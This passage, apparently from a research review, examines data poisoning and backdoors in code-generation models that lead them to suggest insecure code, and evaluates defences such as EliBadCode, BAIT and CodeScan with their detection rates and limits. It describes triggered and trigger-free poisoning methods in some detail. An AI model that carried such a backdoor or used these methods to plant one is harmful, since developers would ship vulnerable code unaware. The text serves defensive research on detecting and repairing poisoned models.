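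In interviews, most users of the generation tool said they had mainly checked whether the code worked. One user of the completion tool had chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted ECB, an insecure one, while trying to fix an unrelated error.

Security experience gave no consistent protection. With the generation tool, the experts accepted insecure code in 11 of 16 cases and the other developers in 22 of 24. With the completion tool, the experts did worse than the others, with 9 of 16 cases against 4 of 24. The others had mostly copied web examples that happened to be secure. Each group had only four experts, and several participants said they had concentrated on making the code work in the limited time.

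People's stated trust in these tools is a poor guide to how they use them. In the survey, 51% of respondents said they often or always trusted code from completion tools, and 12% said the same of generation tools. Yet the professionals in the laboratory accepted far more insecure code from the generation tool. Of the survey respondents who answered a later email about poisoning attacks, 92% were unfamiliar with them.

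The biggest gap in the laboratory study is that no group used an unpoisoned assistant. An ordinary version of CodeGen might also have suggested ECB or a fixed key, so the comparison with the no-tool group can't separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of using an assistant. Oh and colleagues cite two earlier studies of ordinary assistants, with conflicting results. One, with 47 participants, found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code, while the other, with students, found no increase in serious security bugs.

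## Testing and repairing a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't see its training data, so they have to look for signs of poisoning in the model itself. Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger, and others try to reconstruct the insecure code. Only a search for the insecure code can work on a model that has no trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

To reconstruct a trigger, a defender searches for a short piece of text that reliably pushes the model towards one particular output. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ a clean input, $t(x)$ the same input with a trial trigger added, and $y$ a possible output. The search looks for the trigger that minimises

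$$\mathcal{L}(t, y) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(f(t(x)),\, y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that is low when the model gives the answer $y$. In a backdoored model, some trigger should make this loss unusually low for the attacker's chosen output.

EliBadCode, published by Sun and colleagues in 2025, applies this idea to code models in four steps:

1. Discard every token that can't be part of a legal name in the programming language. For CodeBERT and Java, this leaves 15,838 of 50,265 tokens.
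2. Choose where to put the trial trigger in each clean sample. EliBadCode masks each identifier in turn and picks the one that affects the model's answer least. A real trigger works almost anywhere, whereas other disturbances work mainly in sensitive places.
3. Start with five random tokens and repeatedly swap one for another that lowers the loss. After doing this for every possible label, pick the label that stands out and drop any tokens that contribute little.
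4. Add the reconstructed trigger to some clean samples and fine-tune the model's last layer to break the link between the trigger and the label.

The fourth step is called unlearning. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y^*$ for the attacker's output, unlearning minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(t(x)),\, y^*)\big]$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean inputs, and the second pushes it away from the attacker's output when the trigger is present.

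The researchers tested EliBadCode on 27 backdoored models, covering three attacks, three tasks and three small architectures (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder). The table shows percentages before and after the repair, averaged over the architectures. For the two detection tasks, these are attack success rates. For code search, they show how far down the results the triggered snippet appeared, so higher is better.

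| Attack | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodePoisoner | 99.0 → 0.9 | 100 → 4.7 | 9.6 → 25.0 |
| BadCode | 99.8 → 2.6 | 100 → 6.1 | 10.0 → 25.2 |
| AFRAIDOOR | 95.9 → 10.3 | 94.4 → 15.1 | 10.2 → 25.0 |

The repair worked well for the detection tasks but only partly for code search, where the snippets had originally ranked around the middle of the results. It was also less effective against AFRAIDOOR, whose triggers vary from program to program.

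The paper's abstract gives the average loss of accuracy in defect detection as 0.01%, but the detailed results for BadCode show a larger, though still small, average loss of about 1.2 percentage points. The abstract seems to have reported a fraction as a percentage.

The repaired models with the lowest attack success rates have probably learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a fault, rather than simply forgetting it. They pass only 1% to 3% of faulty programs containing the trigger as sound, whereas an unpoisoned defect detector in the KillBadCode experiments passed about 31% of faulty programs. The unlearning formula would teach a model to link the trigger with faults because there are only two labels, so pushing the model away from "sound" pushes it towards "faulty".

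EliBadCode also worked on a one-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, lowering CodePoisoner's success rate to 2.9% for defect detection and 5.2% for clone detection. In these tests too, StarCoder was classifying code rather than generating it.

EliBadCode raised no false alarms when used to test six clean models for poisoning. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The method also needs access to the model's weights and about 30 clean samples per label. With fewer than 20, it failed to find the trigger.

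Natural backdoors can also mislead this kind of search. When Chen and colleagues ran such a search on clean defect detectors, the reconstructed triggers succeeded on 37.7% of inputs in CodeBERT and 68.1% in UniXcoder. A defender who finds a trigger therefore still has to judge whether it is unusually strong.

A model can also have several triggers, but EliBadCode concentrates on the single best one. Chen and colleagues' method, ScanNBT, restarts the search without the tokens it has already used. In one defect-detection test, 93% of the tokens in ScanNBT's triggers were distinct, compared with 21% for EliBadCode, and the two methods took about the same time.

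### Why the search needs a trigger

Trigger reconstruction relies on the model behaving well on $x$ and badly on $t(x)$. A model with trigger-free poisoning already gives the insecure answer to $x$, so there is no trigger to reconstruct.

The search might still return a natural trigger or a meaningless string that happens to confuse the model. After unlearning that string, the model would still give the insecure answer to ordinary requests. EliBadCode would also miss a contextual trigger, such as a formatting style, because it only looks for tokens that can form names.

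Even when there is a trigger, a code generator can write almost any text, so there are too many possible targets to try each one. EliBadCode avoids this problem with defect detectors because they have only two labels. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a seven-token target and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which makes about $3 \times 10^{31}$ possible targets. They adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and the target together, but these were barely better than guessing. Yan and colleagues tried three such methods on 20 poisoned code generators, and none recovered any of the targets.

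*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a way to narrow the search for triggers in generative models. Language models memorise some of their training data, so the right prompts can often make a backdoored model reproduce complete poisoned samples, including the trigger. The method searches this leaked text for possible triggers and checks for internal signals that appear when a trigger is present. A model with trigger-free poisoning might also leak poisoned samples, but they would look like ordinary requests with bad answers, and there would be no trigger to produce those signals.

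### Reconstructing the target

BAIT looks for the attacker's target instead of the trigger. It relies on how language models learn to predict each token from all the tokens before it. A model trained on poisoned samples learns to produce the target after the trigger, but it also learns the order of the target's tokens. Given the target's first token, the model tends to write the rest, even without the trigger.

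Shen and colleagues derived a lower limit for this effect, assuming that the trigger and target never appear in clean data. In their example, 1% of the training data is poisoned, and the model writes the full ten-token target 80% of the time when the trigger is present. Given only the target's opening, without the trigger, the model should still assign each following target token an average probability of at least 0.78.

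The low poisoning rate hardly matters because no clean training answer starts like a poisoned one and then continues differently. Rare triggers are easy to learn for the same reason.

BAIT doesn't know the first token, so it tries every token in the vocabulary. It adds each one to 20 harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues in the same way every time. Its score for a candidate target $a_1, \dots, a_m$ is the average probability of each token given the ones before it:

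$$Q = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\big]$$

A high score means the model writes the same sequence whatever the prompt is about. BAIT flags the model as backdoored if the best score exceeds 0.9. It requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, but not to its weights.

The evaluation covered 153 language models. In the main comparison, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the trigger searches. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give 0.5. BAIT also flagged three commercial OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered two of the three targets exactly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also describes this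 evaluation.

Most of these attacks aimed to make the model repeat one fixed output, such as a propaganda slogan, regardless of what the user asked. Insecure code is different because it has to fit the program around it.

### Why ordinary code misleads BAIT

Programmers repeat themselves far more than other writers do. In an example from Yan and colleagues, adding the word "month" to unrelated prompts makes a code generator list the months of the year every time. BAIT wrongly flags this harmless list as an attacker's target because the sequence never changes.

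BAIT can also miss insecure code when it does appear. A poisoned model may open and process a file in the same unsafe way in ten programs, but use different file and variable names each time. BAIT compares tokens, so it treats these as ten different continuations even though the mistake is the same.

Yan and colleagues measured this second problem by giving BAIT the correct first token, which a real defender wouldn't know. It recovered the full insecure target from only 36 of 84 poisoned models (42.9%).

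### How CodeScan works

CodeScan, the scanner that Yan and colleagues developed, keeps BAIT's idea of supplying a first token but compares the structure of the code instead of its exact wording. It needs only the model's written output. A scan has six steps:

1. Choose a vulnerability and collect 20 clean prompts for it. Each prompt is an ordinary piece of code that stops just before the line where the security choice arises.
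2. Add a candidate first token to all 20 prompts and let the model write up to 60 tokens for each.
3. Convert each output into syntax trees, one line at a time, and replace variable names, constants and function arguments with placeholders. Two lines that differ only in those details then look the same.
4. Group the outputs by structure and check whether one or two groups stand out. If so, follow those groups to the next line. If not, keep the code shared up to that point as a candidate.
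5. Restore the details that the placeholders removed, choosing the most common version of each. This matters because one argument can decide whether a line is secure.
6. Ask a language model, GPT-5 mini, whether a candidate contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, CodeScan flags the model as poisoned. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with another token.

The vulnerability check in step 6 is what keeps a harmless list of months from counting as an attack.

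To decide whether a group stands out in step 4, CodeScan first looks at the two largest groups. If the largest has more than five outputs and is at least twice the size of the next, CodeScan follows it alone. Otherwise it calculates the entropy of the group sizes:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups and $p_i$ is the share of outputs in group $i$. The entropy $H$ is zero when all the outputs have the same structure, and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, when the groups are equal in size. If $H$ is above 85% of the maximum, CodeScan treats the outputs as having no common structure. Otherwise, it follows the two largest groups.

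Suppose 20 outputs fall into groups of 14, 3, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so

$$H = 0.360 + 0.411 + 0.332 + 0.216 \approx 1.32 \text{ bits}$$

The maximum entropy for four groups is 2 bits. The largest group clearly dominates, since 14 is greater than 5 and also more than four times 3, so CodeScan would follow it without needing the entropy. The table compares this example with two others.

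| Group sizes | Entropy (bits) | Share of maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 3, 2, 1 | 1.32 | 66% | Follow the largest group |
| 9, 8, 2, 1 | 1.60 | 80% | Follow the two largest groups |
| 6, 5, 5, 4 | 1.99 | 99% | No common structure |

### How well CodeScan performed

Of the 117 models in the experiments, 84 were the seven-billion-parameter models that Yan and colleagues had poisoned with four earlier attacks, half of them without a trigger. The others were 27 clean models and the six larger models with triggers. The main tests covered cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks and open network connections.

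The researchers compared CodeScan with BAIT and with two simpler methods. One added GPT-5 mini's vulnerability check to BAIT. The other used GPT-5 mini alone to examine the 20 outputs for each token, without first comparing their structure. The researchers limited each scan to about six hours.

| Method | F1, cross-site scripting | F1, certificate checks | F1, open connections | Clean models flagged | Average time |
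|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2 of 27 (7.41%) | 58 minutes |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3 of 27 (11.11%) | 2.9 hours |
| BAIT with GPT-5 mini | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |
| BAIT | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 19 of 27 (70.37%) | 4.5 hours |

These F1 scores cover only the poisoned models, so false alarms on clean models don't lower them. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the right vulnerability in 81. BAIT alone missed 19 and recovered the wrong code from 57, and BAIT with GPT-5 mini missed 66.

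CodeScan is more accurate than BAIT mainly because it doesn't require the outputs to match token by token. GPT-5 mini on its own did almost as well as CodeScan, but it did poorly when it saw only the code that BAIT had selected. Comparing the structure of the outputs mainly saves time, because CodeScan sends GPT-5 mini only the code that keeps recurring. When another method reached the time limit without a result, the researchers let it use the correct first token, but they did not give CodeScan this help.

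CodeScan's false-alarm rate of 7.41% comes from two false alarms among only 27 clean models, which is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 23%. Even at 7.41%, most alarms would be false if poisoned models were rare. For example, if one in 100 were poisoned and CodeScan caught every one, only about 12% of the models it flagged would be poisoned.

Checking a model for more vulnerabilities makes a false alarm more likely. Each clean model counted towards the false-alarm rate for only one of the three vulnerabilities. If every scan had a 7.41% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, scanning a clean model for ten vulnerabilities would flag it 54% of the time.

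### Results with and without a trigger

CodeScan was about equally accurate on both kinds of poisoning. The table shows the average scan time and the number of models from which CodeScan recovered the right vulnerability (calculated from the published precision).

| Vulnerability | With a trigger | Time | Without a trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 13 of 15 | 49 minutes | 15 of 15 | 7 minutes |
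| Certificate checks | 15 of 15 | 116 minutes | 15 of 15 | 64 minutes |
| Open connections | 12 of 12 | 102 minutes | 11 of 12 | 10 minutes |

The difference between 40 of 42 with a trigger and 41 of 42 without one is not statistically significant. The difference in speed is more convincing, because trigger-free scans were faster for every combination of model family and vulnerability, though in one case by only 20 seconds.

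A likely reason is that a model with trigger-free poisoning already tends to write the insecure code in response to the clean prompts. Many first tokens might then lead to that code, so CodeScan can stop early. CodeScan has to steer a backdoored model more strongly toward the insecure code.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the trigger, because the poisoning data also differed. The triggered attacks paired each insecure sample with a secure version that had no trigger, while the trigger-free attacks used only the insecure samples. The trigger-free models were therefore trained on fewer secure answers to the same kind of request, which may have made their tendency to write insecure code stronger and easier to find.

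The trigger-free models also completed existing code. CodeScan has not been shown to work on models like those of Cotroneo and colleagues, which write code from a short description. It should work on these models if the user can supply the first token of the answer, but some chat services may start a new answer instead of continuing from that token.

In tests with different amounts of poison, CodeScan recovered the insecure code from the correct first token even at poisoning rates where ordinary prompts rarely produced it. This held with and without a trigger. For trigger-free poisoning, a scan can therefore reveal more than a few ordinary requests.

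### What a scan can miss

The defender has to name the vulnerability and supply suitable prompts. A clean result for cross-site scripting doesn't rule out weak encryption. The prompts may miss an attack that depends on one company's files or an unusual coding style. None of the four attacks tested used formatting style as a trigger.

Few kinds of vulnerability have been tested. In a smaller experiment, CodeScan also found path traversal and unsafe loading of stored data in all six models tested, taking 8 seconds to 11 minutes per model. All six had explicit triggers, so the evidence on trigger-free poisoning covers only the three main vulnerabilities.

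In one model poisoned with three versions of the same flaw, CodeScan found only two. It would still have flagged the model, but a defender who removed only the code it recovered would have left some of the poison behind.

When the researchers backdoored another CodeLlama model with all three main vulnerabilities, CodeScan found them all, but the three scans took about nine hours in total. The slowest took 5.4 hours, close to the limit.

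The result also depends on the model that judges the code. GPT-5 mini once accepted an invalid expression as a real vulnerability. In another test, the researchers disguised the insecure code so that GPT-5 mini would not recognise it. CodeScan recovered the code when given the correct first token, but a person had to identify it as vulnerable. Using an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as the judge also worked but took about three times as long.

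A correct finding may still reflect a habit the model learned from careless programmers, so the user should also scan the original base model for comparison.

### Repair without a known trigger

A defender who can't reconstruct a trigger could still try to repair the model, most simply by continuing to train it on trusted data. Sun and colleagues tested this as a comparison for EliBadCode, with the same settings and amount of data but without the reconstructed trigger. The backdoors in the defect and clone detectors still worked on 92% to 99% of triggered inputs. In code search, triggered snippets moved from about 10% of the way down the results to about 15% or 16%.

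Clean samples contain no trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to one. This comparison doesn't show that more thorough retraining would fail, though, because it used only a tenth of the original amount of training data and probably updated only the model's last layer, as EliBadCode does.

Retraining could work better against trigger-free poisoning, because a trusted set can contain secure answers to the requests that the attacker targeted. Suppose a model was trained on 20 insecure and 20 secure answers to one kind of request. Adding 160 trusted answers to the same kind of request would reduce the insecure share from 50% to 10%, while adding 160 answers about something else would leave it at 50%. The real effect could be smaller, since doubling the dataset only slightly weakened Aghakhani and colleagues' attacks.

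To prune a model, the defender runs trusted inputs through it, deletes the network units that stay mostly inactive and usually fine-tunes the rest. The method assumes that a backdoor uses units that clean inputs leave idle. This assumption is less plausible for trigger-free poisoning, because an ordinary request for the targeted task activates the insecure behaviour. The units involved may be the same ones the model needs to do the task properly.

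Another approach alters the training loss so that unusual samples have less influence. Standard training penalises a model by $-\log p$, where $p is the probability it gave to the answer in the training data. The penalty grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a few surprising samples can have a large effect on the weights. DeCE limits this effect to stop the model from fitting triggers too closely. It works during training, so using it on a finished model requires retraining.

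Chen and colleagues tested DeCE on natural backdoors and compared it with unlearning the reconstructed triggers. The table averages their results for CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. The first three rows show the percentage of the time that the triggers worked. In the last row, a higher number is better.

| Task | No defence | DeCE | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 37.4 | 42.4 | 2.9 |
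| Code summarisation | 9.1 | 10.8 | 3.5 |
| Code repair | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Code search, position in results | 27.3 | 34.6 | 48.7 |

DeCE weakened the triggers somewhat in code search and code repair but made them slightly more effective in the other two tasks. Unlearning did much better, although it was given the triggers to remove. Natural triggers come from patterns in genuine data, so these results don't show how well DeCE would work against planted ones.

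The effect of limiting the influence of surprising samples is harder to predict for trigger-free poisoning. If only a few of the answers to a request are insecure, the limit might help the model ignore them. If most are insecure, the secure answers become the surprising samples, and the limit could strengthen the attack.

None of these repair experiments used trigger-free poisoning. The retraining test used planted triggers, and the DeCE test used natural ones. Rubel and colleagues also got their best protection from repairing the finished model, but their attacks depended on patterns in a developer's prompt. To test a repair against trigger-free poisoning, researchers would need to count insecure answers to ordinary requests before and after the repair, and compare both counts with an unpoisoned model's.
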